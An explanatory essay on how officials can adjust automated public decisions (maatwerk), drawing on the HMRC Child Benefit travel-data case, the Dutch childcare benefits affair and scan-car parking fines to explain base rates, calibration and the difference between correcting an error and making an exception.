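# Case-by-case adjustment (maatwerk) in automated public decisions when the model is almost always right

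## Automated public decisions and the official's room to adjust them

Public bodies use computer models to handle the millions of decisions they have to make about benefits, taxes, fines and permits. A model here means any software that uses data about a person to produce a decision, a recommendation, a score or a selection for review. Some models only apply fixed rules or compare two databases. Others learn from past cases which features tend to go with, for example, an incorrect application. However good a model is, it will be wrong about some people, and it will sometimes correctly apply a rule to someone the rule was never meant to affect. The remedy is *maatwerk*, the Dutch term for a decision that an official fits to the person's circumstances.

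The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes how Maria (not her real name), a mother in Belfast, lost her Child Benefit in 2025 after a short break in Italy. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, generally pays this benefit only to people who live in the UK, and it had begun to compare its list of claimants with the Home Office's travel records. Maria flew out from Belfast and came home through Dublin. Nobody checks passports at the Irish land border, so the Home Office had a record of her departure but not her return, and the comparison wrongly indicated that she no longer lived in the UK. HMRC stopped the payments and asked her for three months of bank statements, a letter from her child's school and hospital records.

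HMRC knew about this weakness. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a 2024 pilot in which experienced staff first searched payroll tax records for signs that a claimant still worked in the UK. This removed 12% of the matches before anyone received a letter. The check takes judgement, because a gap in pay, an occupational pension or an international employer can all mislead. When HMRC scaled up in August 2025, the experienced staff were not yet available, so it used temporary staff. It thought the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after payments had stopped. It then opened 23,794 enquiries. The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of the investigated matches concerned ineligible people, compared with 54% in the pilot, although HMRC attributes the drop to its later decision to let people confirm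 their eligibility by telephone. The rollout saved £60 million, but over 8,000 eligible claimants lost their payments without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. Whether the payroll check would have spared Maria depends on how she earned her living, because payroll records leave out the self-employed.

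### Maatwerk, discretion, hardship clause, override

Maatwerk literally means "made to measure". The Dutch cabinet explained what it meant by the word in a letter of January 2020, printed in *Modernisering van de overheid* (2020), a series of papers of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. An agency can adapt its contact with a citizen, for instance by phoning someone who cannot manage an online form. It can also adapt the substance of a decision, meaning what the person receives, owes or may do. Adapting the substance is harder, and this is the kind of maatwerk at issue once a model has produced an output.

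To adapt the substance of a decision, an official needs discretion, which is the room that law and organisation leave to choose between decisions. An agency can remove room that the law allows, for example through a work instruction that prescribes the same answer every time. The cabinet warned agencies against this in its letter. Some statutes contain a hardship clause, which allows departure from a rule when its result would be unreasonably harsh. The study behind the letter examined five schemes at five large Dutch agencies and found few such clauses in the relevant laws, though general administrative law also requires proportionate decisions. An official who departs from the model's output makes an override. An override may correct an error, as in Maria's case, or make an exception to a rule that the model applied correctly, and the two need different justifications.

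The cabinet called maatwerk for everyone impossible and undesirable. In *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, Ranchordas (2024) accepts that digital government tends to treat citizens as data points, but holds that tailor-made solutions should remain exceptional and proportionate, because a general turn to individual treatment conflicts with consistency, efficiency and the rule of law. On equal treatment, the cabinet argued that if someone's special interests justify a different outcome, the cases were not equal to begin with. That seems too quick, because the argument works only if the official can say what makes this case different, in terms that would also hold for the next person with the same facts. Otherwise, officials could find "special circumstances" simply because they feel sorry for someone.

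### Where an official can still step in

How much room is left depends on what the model is there to do.

Some models make decisions without anyone in the agency looking at the file before the citizen gets the result. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and that they settle about 90% of the 11 million tax returns citizens file each year. Officials can intervene before the decision, by writing rules that divert awkward files to an official, or after it, when somebody objects. Intervening afterwards can be difficult. In the agencies the chapter describes, staff who withdrew a decision sometimes could not delete its code from the system and could only attach a note that it was inaccurate. By then, other agencies might have used the code in their own decisions.

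Universal Credit, the main British means-tested benefit, had a flaw of this kind. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, describes how the system counted some claimants' income twice in one month and not at all in another because weekends and bank holidays shifted the date on which employers paid monthly wages. Danielle Johnson and others sued, and the case reached the Court of Appeal as *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020). Hall, in *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages*, explains that the judges found it irrational for the minister to offer no other way of calculating these people's earnings. The department replied that the judgment affected "a small minority of claimants in very specific circumstances", as reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. That was no doubt true, but maatwerk exists for people in such circumstances.

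Other models recommend an outcome, which takes effect only when an official confirms it. In principle this leaves the most room for adjustment, since the official can simply refuse. Officials who enter the data can also, less visibly, interpret a form generously or adjust what they type until the system produces the outcome they want. Zouridis and colleagues count this among the last forms of discretion that such systems leave. It may help the citizen, but it leaves no record from which the agency could learn that its rule or model was at fault.

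Some models only select people for review, as HMRC's travel matching did. The official's chance to adjust the outcome comes after a name is listed and before anything happens to that person. The payroll check took place in that interval, and moving it removed the chance. If payment stops as soon as a name is listed, the selection works as a decision, whatever the agency calls it. HMRC treated the pilot's results as support for stopping payments at once, without hearing from people first, because 61% of the pilot's enquiries had ended in a finding of ineligibility, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. For the second rollout, in March 2026, HMRC restored the early payroll check and gave claimants a month to answer before it suspended anything.

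### From the counter to the designers

In the older kind of agency, the officials who dealt directly with citizens had discretion. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such organisations street-level bureaucracies in 1980. Their rules left room for judgement, and their staff had far too little time to investigate every file. Zouridis and colleagues describe Dutch officials of that period who usually knew the applicant personally and worked with few detailed rules and hardly any outside control. This discretion also allowed unequal treatment. By informal custom, women students received a smaller study grant than men, because they were assumed to be able to sew their own clothes.

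At first, computers only typed out the letters. Later they supplied standard paragraphs, and then the decision itself, while the official keyed in the form and checked the result. In this screen-level bureaucracy, the official's discretion is limited to reading the form and choosing what to enter. During the 1990s agencies automated the entry of forms too, and later citizens did that work themselves over the internet. In 2002 Bovens and Zouridis named the resulting organisation the system-level bureaucracy. Its core is the information system, and the people who build it make the choices that matter. They decide how to turn a legal concept into a variable, which database to trust, and which files are too unusual for the computer to handle. These designers have in effect taken over the street-level official's job, "although they never see an individual case".

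The 2020 chapter extends the argument to data analysts, who search for patterns in the files and so influence whom the agency will check. It also describes loose supervision of the people who build the systems. At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers works in a separate building, thinks up improvements and proposes them to management. Ministers and managers keep formal authority. But in the child benefit and income tax systems that van Eck studied in 2015 and 2016, even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process, so it is hard to see how a minister could supervise those rules. Where people still decide, the computer usually determines which files reach them.

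HMRC's rollout fits this account well. Operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed at a workshop in May 2025 to move the payroll check. In doing so, they exercised more discretion over the 23,794 cases than any of the temporary staff who later handled them. HMRC's internal auditors later found that no senior official had been responsible for the scheme as a whole and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the change.

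Zouridis and colleagues limit their claim to large agencies that produce decisions in bulk. They also cite 2007 research by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that officials in such agencies keep some freedom of interpretation, but out of management's sight. Zouridis and colleagues say the new systems treat people more fairly because the prejudices of individual officials no longer influence who gets a benefit. The childcare benefits affair makes that claim hard to accept without qualification.

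### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents who work or study can claim back part of the cost of registered day care, from about a third for those with high incomes to as much as 96% for those with low incomes. The tax authorities pay in advance and settle the exact amount later, so a parent can end up owing money. From 2011 the government enforced the scheme more and more strictly because it feared fraud. In 2013 the tax authorities added a "risk classification model". Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked, largely from an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority.

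The developers had compared old applications that turned out correct with ones that turned out incorrect, and had derived several dozen risk factors for incorrect applications. A new application received points for each factor that applied to it, and the total was its risk score. One factor was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it scored higher. The government disputed that this made nationality a risk factor. Amnesty International rightly rejected this argument, because scoring people on whether they have Dutch citizenship is scoring them on nationality.

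Applications with a low score went through automatically. Those with the highest scores went to an official for manual review, and the parents' payments stopped at once. The official was told that the score was high but not why, and so could not tell whether an odd figure or the applicant's nationality had raised it. With no specific suspicion to check, the official had to search the whole file for a fault, and a determined search through a family's paperwork will often find one. The official could then label the parent a fraudster, however minor the fault.

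The authorities then took an all-or-nothing approach. A missing signature on the contract with the day-care centre, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own contribution, was enough for them to reclaim everything they had paid and end future payments. The sums easily ran into tens of thousands of euros, and parents on low incomes often owed the most because they had received the most. Parents labelled as having shown "deliberate intent or gross negligence" also lost the right to repay in instalments. The authorities applied this label by default, without checking the person's intentions, to every supposed fraudster who had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. The €3,000 threshold was part of a work process that required no model, and its only purpose was to get through thousands of requests for payment plans faster.

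Officials could have made exceptions at several points, but each time the system discouraged it. Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. The fraud unit had to recover enough money to cover its own costs, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible whether or not the accusation was sound. The cabinet's letter to the Tweede Kamer says that Dutch agencies more widely left maatwerk to the objection and appeal stage, which many citizens lack the knowledge or stamina to pursue. In 2016 and 2017, four public advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could push people into serious debt. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The government offered them at least €30,000 each, but Amnesty International objected that this remedy also ignored individual circumstances.

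Amnesty International does not blame the algorithm for all of this. The model did much to determine who came under scrutiny, but the size of the debt came from the rules and from the way the authorities read them. If the authorities had applied the law in the same way but used a flawless model, which selected only applications that really contained a mistake, the parent with the missing signature would still have lost everything, and the model would have found more parents like her. If they had instead kept their model but reclaimed only what each mistake was worth, a forgotten signature would not have led to a ruinous debt. Non-Dutch parents would still have faced more suspensions and more suspicion, which is a serious wrong in itself.

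Even the discrimination came only partly from the model. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality, which required no technology more advanced than a database query.

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, reinterpreted the existing provisions, giving the tax authorities more room for maatwerk in individual cases. Parliament did not have to change the statute first. Some of the harshness had therefore come from the earlier interpretation of the law, which an individual reviewer with a stack of high-score files was in a poor position to challenge.

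A better model would have prevented some of the harm, but for some parents it would have made no difference. Agencies nevertheless tend to judge these systems by how often they are right, and by that measure even HMRC's travel matching can look impressive. The pilot covered a random sample of 200,000 claimants. HMRC opened enquiries into 3,656 of them and found 61% of those ineligible. It suspended payments to the other 1,400 or so, about 0.7% of the sample, without such a finding. A manager who knows only that last percentage and is short of experienced staff can reasonably ask why any of them should check the work of a model that is nearly always right.

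## What "right in 99 of 100 cases" says and leaves out

The 0.7% that might reassure a manager at HMRC is a share of all 200,000 claimants in the pilot, most of whom the travel matching did not affect. The same 1,400 people make up 39% of the claimants HMRC opened enquiries into. An official handling one of those enquiries needs the 39% figure, because it is the chance that HMRC has stopped the payments of someone it cannot show to be ineligible.

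An accuracy figure of 99%, even if it is correct, can leave many people with wrong decisions. An agency that makes 100,000 decisions with a 1% error rate gets 1,000 of them wrong, affecting 1,000 people if each decision concerns a different person. The figure does not show who these people are, or what the model's outputs were compared with to determine that 99% were right.

### Accuracy and the base rate

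Suppose an agency pays a benefit to 100,000 people, and 1,000 of them are ineligible. The base rate, which is the share of recipients who are ineligible, is then 1%. The agency uses a model that flags people as ineligible. The model's sensitivity is the share of ineligible people it flags, and its specificity is the share of eligible people it does not flag. Both are 99% in this example.

The model then flags 990 of the 1,000 ineligible people and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,000 eligible people, which is another 990. These errors are false flags. Statisticians call a table of the four possible outcomes a confusion matrix.

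| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Eligible | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,980 | 98,020 | 100,000 |

*Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study of how to measure discrimination by algorithms, defines accuracy as the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. Here, 990 plus 98,010 of the 100,000 predictions are correct, so accuracy is 99%. Yet half of the 1,980 flagged people are eligible.

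The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of eligible people whom the model flags, here 1%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who are eligible, here 50%. An official who opens a flagged file is therefore as likely to find an eligible person as an ineligible one. The flag still raises the chance of ineligibility from 1% to 50%, so it is a good reason to open the file, but not to stop a payment.

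A model that flags nobody would also be 99% accurate, because it would be right about all 99,000 eligible people and wrong only about the 1,000 ineligible ones. Anyone who looks only at accuracy therefore cannot distinguish it from a model that finds nearly all ineligible people but also wrongly flags 990 eligible ones.

The low base rate causes this. If sensitivity and specificity stay at 99%, accuracy stays at 99% too, but the share of false flags changes enormously with the group on which the agency uses the model:

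| Ineligible people among 100,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 49,500 | 500 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 900 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 999 | 91% |

If a developer tests the model on old files, half of which concern ineligible people, 99 of every 100 flags will be right. When the agency then runs the same model on all its recipients, a smaller share of whom are ineligible, only one flag in two will be right, even if the test was done correctly. An agency that buys a model should therefore ask how common ineligibility was in the test files before it relies on the result.

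Where ineligibility is rare, specificity matters far more to the flagged person than sensitivity does. If the developer raises sensitivity in the example to 100%, the model finds ten more ineligible people and makes as many false flags as before. If the developer raises specificity to 99.9% instead, false flags fall from 990 to 99, which is 9% of all flags. Developers can often reach that specificity by requiring stronger evidence before the model flags anyone, but the model will then miss more ineligible people. The number of false flags an agency can accept depends on what happens after a flag, since a phone call does far less damage than a stopped payment.

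### Parking fines by scan car

Dutch municipalities run a system of this kind on a large scale. Drivers register their number plate when they pay for parking, and camera cars drive past to check parked vehicles. One supplier claims a rate of 1,200 vehicles an hour. Software reads each plate from a photograph and looks it up in a national register of parking rights. It deletes the data if it finds a valid right and otherwise sends the case to an official, who decides whether to impose a fine. Legally, the fine is an additional tax assessment, and in most municipalities it adds €78.80 in costs to the unpaid parking charge.

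*Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives national estimates for 2024. At least 40 municipalities used scan cars, which made 250 to 375 million scans a year. These scans led to 3 to 5 million fines and 500,000 to 750,000 objections, of which the municipalities upheld 300,000 to 450,000. Most of these numbers are rough because the authority extrapolated them from nine municipalities to the 40 largest. Upheld objections come to about 10% of the fines, but the authority expects the true share of wrongful fines to be higher, since some people pay a wrongful fine without objecting. DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) reported this 10% minimum as the actual share.

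The authority uses the averages from the nine municipalities to show how good such a system can look. Of every 1,000 scans, 11 lead to a fine, 2 to an objection and 1 to an upheld objection. The authority assumes that one more driver per 1,000 scans gets a wrongful fine and does not object. That makes 2 wrongful fines per 1,000 scans, so the specificity is 99.8%. If the scan car never misses an unpaid vehicle, its sensitivity is 100%. By those measures it beats the imaginary benefit model. But at some 370 million scans a year, an error rate of 0.2% means about 750,000 wrongful fines.

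The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens puts the false discovery rate in this example at 15%, which fits 750,000 wrongful fines out of some 5 million, although its own figure of 2 out of 11 would give 18%. This difference matters less than the assumption about drivers who did not object, because they account for half of the 750,000 and nobody has counted them. The authority recommends that municipalities investigate a sample of the fines to which nobody objected.

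The plate-reading software is very accurate, but it only identifies the letters and digits on a plate. Municipalities often cite its accuracy as if it described the whole process. An official on foot can walk round the vehicle and notice that someone is unloading it, or that something is wrong with the plate. The software uses still photographs taken in passing, and an official who judges the case from an office usually has little other evidence.

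When members of parliament asked about the findings, Minister Heerma replied that municipalities are responsible for their own parking enforcement. According to Gemeente.nu's *(Onterechte) parkeerboetes door scanauto’s zijn primair verantwoordelijkheid van gemeenten* (2026), he also pointed out that in the municipalities studied an employee still checks the results before imposing a fine. That is true, but it makes the figures worse, because the wrongful fines were imposed despite this check. In four of the nine municipalities, employees check entirely remotely. In three, they send a colleague to the street when they are in doubt, and in two someone always goes to look.

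None of this proves that scan cars have a higher error rate than officials on foot. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens admits that its data are too incomplete for that comparison, although one of its headline findings is that municipalities make mistakes more often with scan cars. That finding is plausible if it refers to the number of mistakes, because the cars check so many more vehicles, but it lacks support if it refers to the error rate.

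### Right compared with what?

An objection to a parking fine can be upheld even when the scan car made no error. The newspaper De Telegraaf asked 27 municipalities about their scan-car fines, and 18 replied. According to Autovisie's *Scanauto’s maken veel fouten*, drivers objected to almost a fifth of the fines, and municipalities withdrew about one in nine of all fines. In many of those cases, the driver had paid but mistyped the plate, so the scan car correctly found no parking right for the plate on the vehicle. In others, the software had misread the plate or the GPS had recorded the wrong location. AutoWeek's *Lang niet elke boete die door een scanauto wordt uitgeschreven is terecht* adds the example of a driver who had parked wrongly because of a medical emergency, and the municipality cancelled the fine.

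If "right" means that the output matches the register, the system was right about the typing error and may well have been right about the emergency, but it was wrong in both cases if "right" means that the fine survives an objection. An engineer and an ombudsman could therefore count the same fines correctly and report very different error rates.

How often objections succeed also depends on who judges them. The Dutch magazine LINDA. cites figures from the broadcaster NOS for four large cities. Utrecht and Rotterdam upheld 75% of objections, Amsterdam 66% and The Hague 37%. The Hague's scan cars may be more accurate, or its drivers may object on weaker grounds, but the city may also accept fewer excuses. A municipality that measures errors by upheld objections can lower its measured error rate by rejecting more objections or making it harder to object.

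Developers of models that learn from data more often test them against past decisions. The government's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021) describe how Rotterdam built a model to estimate the risk that something was wrong with a person's welfare benefit. The developers searched for patterns in old investigations into whether benefits were lawful, then tested those patterns on other old investigations they had set aside. This is a sound way to find out whether a model can reproduce the investigators' conclusions, but it can't show whether those conclusions were right.

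The past decisions a model learns from may not have been right. Weerts cites research on DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, which checked whether students who received the grant for living away from home really did. Its staff selected students with a non-European migration background for a home visit six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin. A model trained on those choices would learn to repeat them, and would score better the more closely it did.

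An invented example, loosely modelled on the childcare benefits affair, shows how the worse model can score higher on a test. Suppose officials decided 100,000 files and, in 2,000 of them, reclaimed a whole year's benefit because of a missing signature. A court later rules that this was too harsh, and that the officials were right in all the other files. One model agrees with the officials in 99,000 files, including all 2,000 with a missing signature. It scores 99% against the old decisions but is right in only 97% of the files by the court's standard. A second model makes the same 1,000 mistakes in the other files but decides the 2,000 as the court would. It is right in 99% of the files but agrees with the officials in only 97%, so a developer who knows only the old decisions will choose the first model.

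Past decisions are also incomplete. Weerts points out that in fraud detection, an agency knows the answer only for people it has investigated. Without further assumptions, nobody can reliably estimate how many honest people the model flags or how many dishonest ones it misses. The best remedy is to investigate a random sample, but the data specialists Weerts interviewed sometimes found that hard to justify. For example, inspectors may feel they are wasting their time on files in which they expect to find nothing. The sample also has to be large when violations are rare. If 1% of people are ineligible, a thousand random files will contain only about ten of them, too few to reliably estimate how many the model misses.

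Sometimes the developer has good data about the wrong thing. Weerts describes an American model that was supposed to find patients who needed extra care and used the cost of past care as a stand-in for need. Insurance covered patients of colour less well on average, so less money went to their care, and they received lower scores than white patients who were just as ill. Even perfect predictions of cost could have been poor estimates of need.

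For the citizen, the most important standard is the outcome the law intends for someone in their situation. No database contains that outcome. To determine it, an agency would have to take a sample of cases, establish the facts independently of the model, and have people who know the purpose of the rule decide what should have happened. Those people will sometimes disagree. Most agencies will therefore keep using standards that are easier to apply, and they should at least say which one they use. Someone can check the claim "The output agrees with our officials' decisions from 2015 to 2018 in 99% of cases", but not "The model is 99% right", because it doesn't state what the output was compared with.

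### Why errors cluster

Suppose the agency with 100,000 recipients decides every month whether to pay each of them, and 1% of its decisions are wrong. If the errors fall at random, about 11,400 people will get at least one wrong decision in a year, and nearly all of them will get only one. But the model would be just as accurate if it were wrong about the same 1,000 people every month, and each of them would then get twelve wrong decisions a year. Weerts stresses that accuracy measured over a group describes how reliable the predictions are for the group as a whole, not for an individual case within it.

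Real errors tend to follow the second pattern, because the circumstances that mislead a model usually persist. HMRC's matching went wrong for Maria because she came home through Dublin, and the same could happen to anyone else in Belfast who travelled that way. Universal Credit miscounted income only for claimants whose pay dates fell awkwardly. An unusual circumstance may affect so few people that overall accuracy hardly changes, even if the output is wrong for every one of them.

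Odd or missing data have the same effect. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft on how people should check algorithms, gives two examples. A misplaced comma can turn an ordinary amount into an exceptionally high one, which an algorithm may treat as a sign of fraud, while an official would quickly recognise the typing error. An address field may be empty because the person has a protected address. An official can ask why, whereas the software may produce the same wrong result each time it processes the file. Data quality can also depend on who supplies the data. Weerts notes that childminders and private landlords often cannot deliver data as professionally as day-care chains and housing associations can, so agencies may check childminders' and private landlords' customers more often.

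A simple model may also capture the patterns of the majority well and those of a minority badly, which is hard to detect when there are few cases from that minority. If the model is wrong about 10% of a group and an auditor checks ten randomly chosen files from it, there is a 35% chance that the auditor will find no errors. Errors also arise when parliament changes the conditions for a benefit, because the old decisions from which the model learned no longer show who is entitled to it. These errors affect the people whose position the new law changed.

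With scan cars, such errors can pile up on one person. *Algoritmes in actie* (van den Berg and van Berkel, 2025) describes a woman from the east of the Netherlands who regularly received parking fines from a city she had never visited. The software misread another car's dented number plate as hers. She could prove her innocence every time, but each successful objection only cancelled that fine. The plate stayed dented, so the fines kept coming, and she eventually grew tired of the struggle.

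Another driver told the municipality about a new number plate, but the municipality failed to save the change properly. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that this driver received nine wrongful fines in a short time, and a wheel clamp. Scan cars check the same street more often than officials on foot did, and fines now arrive by post days later instead of being left under the windscreen wiper, so a driver can get several more before learning of the first. In January 2025, seven of the nine municipalities required drivers to pay while an objection was pending, although some have since changed this. The authority estimates that five fines in one day can in theory grow to €1,000 within three weeks.

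Holders of a disabled parking card are at risk of errors as a group. The card is a piece of paper behind the windscreen and belongs to a person rather than a vehicle, so it is not normally in the register of number plates. The official who checks the photographs may also miss it. Van den Berg and van Berkel explain that attempts to link a digital card to a number plate created new work for holders, who have to register again in each municipality they visit. A disabled child whose carers drive different cars may need a new link several times a day. These errors barely affect the system's accuracy because it works well for most drivers.

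Human errors are usually more scattered than software errors. An official may misread a plate one day and read it correctly the next, or a colleague may judge the same photograph differently, so the person concerned has some chance that the next decision will be right. Software that reads a dent in the plate as another letter will probably do so whenever the car passes under similar conditions. Officials who share a prejudice can repeat an error just as consistently, as the investigation of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants for childcare benefits showed. But once somebody has found the cause of a machine error, a single repair can end it for everyone affected, whereas a manager can hardly correct a hundred officials' lapses of attention at once. To find that cause, someone has to recognise that nine separate objections come from the same fault.

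### What an official can learn from a confidence score

Many models that learn from past cases produce a score as well as a flag. The score may run from 0 to 1, and the agency might investigate everyone who scores 0.6 or higher. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the person is ineligible only if the model is calibrated, which means that its scores match how often the predicted outcome occurs. In Weerts's example, 30% of all people to whom a calibrated model gives a score of 0.3 have the predicted outcome.

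If a model is calibrated, about 5 of every 100 people flagged with a score of 0.95 will be eligible, compared with about 35 of every 100 flagged with a score of 0.65. An official with little time can therefore expect to find more false flags in the lower-scoring group. Calibration alone does not make a model useful. If 1% of 100,000 recipients are ineligible, a model that gives every recipient a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but does not help an official tell eligible recipients from ineligible ones.

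Even a well-calibrated score is an average over everyone who received it. Suppose 10,000 people score 0.9 and 9,000 of them are ineligible. Suppose also that 9,500 of the 10,000 have ordinary files, of whom 94% are ineligible, and 500 have a protected address, of whom 14% are. The score is correct for the group as a whole but badly wrong for the 500. For an official who knows that a person has a protected address, that fact is more informative than the score. But the official will seldom know the 14% figure, because the agency would first have to investigate enough of these people to calculate it.

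The meaning of a score also depends on the cases used to calibrate it. If the developers used past decisions, a score of 0.9 means that officials would have rejected nine in ten people with that score, rightly or wrongly. If they used only people whom the agency had already selected for investigation, the scores will probably be too high for recipients in general, because far fewer of them are ineligible. The same thing happens when an agency moves a benefit model from a test set in which half the people are ineligible to a population in which 1% are.

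A high score is most misleading when the case is unlike those the model was trained on. The model calculates a score for any file with the right fields, and unless the developers have built a separate check for unfamiliar cases, an unfamiliar file will not necessarily score lower. It can even score higher, because an extreme value, such as the amount with the misplaced comma, may push the score further towards fraud. Similarly, a dent can turn one letter into another legible letter, so the plate reader might give a high score to the wrong plate.

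Missing data can hide the problem altogether. Weerts explains that developers often fill an empty field with a substitute, such as the average or most common age in the training data. This allows the model to calculate a score, but it also makes an unusual file look ordinary. Unless the screen shows which values are substitutes, the official sees a score that partly describes an average person and cannot tell that the agency lacks a fact that may decide the case.

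## Correcting an error and making an exception

An official may discover that the software filled an empty age field with an average, and that the person's real age leads to a different decision. The official can correct this error without questioning the rule, because the output is wrong under the rule itself. An official makes an exception when the data are correct and the model has applied the rule as parliament wrote it, but the official overrides the output because the result is unacceptable for this person.

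A more accurate model reduces the need to correct errors, but not the need to make exceptions. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions. In 1,000 of them the output is wrong under the rule, and in another 300 the output follows the rule correctly but the result is unacceptable. The model is 99% accurate, and officials have good reason to override 1,300 outputs. If developers raise accuracy to 99.9%, 100 errors and 300 exceptions remain. At 100% accuracy there are still 300 exceptions, and perhaps a few more, because the old model may have spared some people a harsh rule by mistake. If the agency gives officials less time for each file as the model improves, few additional errors may go uncorrected, but people who need an exception will have less chance of getting one.

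Those 300 outputs would count as errors too if the test compared every output with the outcome the law intends. But people would first have to decide what that outcome is in each of the 300 cases, so they would still be making the exceptions, only earlier.

### Four cases

Four invented cases show how the two kinds of override differ in practice.

A woman applies for rent benefit and uploads her payslip. The software misreads €1,950 as €7,950 and rejects her application because that figure is above the income limit. An official who looks at the payslip needs no discretion to correct the error. Any colleague should reach the same conclusion, and an official who has seen the mistake has no good reason to leave it. The same would be true if the software had misread the figure in her favour.

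A man applies for a benefit nine days after the deadline. He had a stroke four weeks before the deadline and left hospital on the day it passed. The model compares the deadline with the date of his application and has both dates right. If the rule is simply that late applications fail, an official who accepts his application makes an exception and has to explain why the deadline should not count against him. The official could argue that a deadline exists to make people apply promptly, which it cannot do when someone is too ill to apply. A letter from the hospital proves where he was, but not that this should matter. The official also needs a legal basis for departing from the rule, such as a hardship clause or the duty to decide proportionately.

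A woman on welfare receives about €40 worth of groceries from her mother every week. Recipients must report gifts so that the agency can deduct them, and she never did. When this comes out in a review, the software correctly calculates that she received €2,080 too much over the year and proposes that the agency reclaim it and add a fine. Nobody disputes the facts. An official who wants to let her off has to argue that the rule targets people with a hidden income, and that groceries from a mother are not that. This is harder to defend than the hospital case, because €2,080 is a lot of money to someone on welfare, and another recipient may have no mother who can help. A payslip has only one correct reading, but an official making an exception can choose how far to go, for example by dropping the fine and reclaiming part of the money, or by only asking her to report the groceries from now on.

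A woman takes in her terminally ill sister for the sister's last months. The agency pays less to anyone who shares a home with another adult, because sharing saves money. She truthfully reports that two adults live at her address, but no form has a question about why the second moved in. If the law exempts people who take in a relative to nurse them, whoever designed the form left out a necessary question, and the output is wrong. If it doesn't, the output is right and only an exception can help her. The data and the output are the same in both cases. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, call this problem partial observability. When a model's data don't distinguish two kinds of people, it treats them the same way, and that treatment usually suits only one of them.

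### Where the line blurs

The sister's case shows that the facts alone do not determine whether an override corrects an error or makes an exception. The same is true of the man in hospital. If the rule excuses applicants who could not help being late, but the designers programmed only the deadline, then the software has applied only part of the rule, and the official who accepts his late application is correcting an error.

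Many rules also contain words whose meaning is open to argument. An official who decides that food from a parent is not a "gift" under the law may see this as applying the rule, while a stricter colleague sees it as making an exception. A court ruling on such a question can change whether a whole group of decisions count as exceptions or as applications of the rule. Before the Council of State's judgment of 23 October 2019, a Dutch official who reclaimed only part of a parent's childcare benefit was departing from the rule as the tax authorities interpreted it. After the judgment, the same decision could be a correct application of the law.

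For models that learn from past cases, the meaning of the output also has to be clear. A flag that means "this person is ineligible" is wrong whenever the person is eligible, but one that means "this file is worth checking" may have been reasonable even if the official finds nothing.

An official who is unsure whether they are correcting an error or making an exception can ask what would have to change for the next person with the same facts to get the right result automatically. They are correcting an error if better data, a better form or better software would be enough, and making an exception if the rule would have to change.

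The label matters because it determines who has to act. If an official quietly enters an earlier application date for the man in hospital, nobody who could change the deadline rule learns that it caused a problem. If the official reports the output as an error, developers may try to repair software that worked correctly. If the agency treats the misread payslip as a special case, the woman receives as a favour what she was entitled to, and the software goes on misreading other people's payslips.

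### The argument for individual judgement

Someone has to notice that a rule does not suit a particular person, and many people assume that only another person can do so. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines this assumption. He observes that people who want human judgement to temper algorithms often appeal, without saying so, to the idea that each case needs assessment on its own merits, without comparison with earlier cases or generalisation from them. He calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. The argument has three premises:

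1. Each case deserves an assessment on its own merits.
2. Generalisation from other cases cannot provide such an assessment, and an algorithm can only generalise.
3. Human judgement can provide it.

If all three are true, decisions for which individual justice matters need a human. Binns distinguishes individual justice from consistency and from fairness or non-discrimination, so even if the argument is sound, it does not show that individual justice must always come first.

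The idea that each case deserves an assessment on its own merits is most convincing where the state blames someone. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) imagines a concert at which 99% of the audience has not bought a ticket. A person who did buy one faces prosecution because the statistics make it likely that she did not. A model that labelled everyone a gatecrasher would be right in 99 of 100 cases. But buying a ticket would make no difference to what happens to her, and the court would punish her for what other people did. Geddes is writing about criminal law, but a benefits agency would do the same if it fined a claimant because people with her characteristics usually conceal income.

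The American law professor Aziz Huq accepts part of this. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, he borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith about a laptop whose screen is blue 90% of the time. Someone who knows only this statistic and someone who looks at the screen may both believe it is blue now. If it had been another colour, only the person who looked would have believed otherwise. Huq concludes that statistics are a poor basis for penalties, because a penalty that does not depend on what someone did cannot deter anyone from doing it. He sees no comparable objection to using statistics for predictions, and thinks the interest in deterrence belongs to the state, not to the individual.

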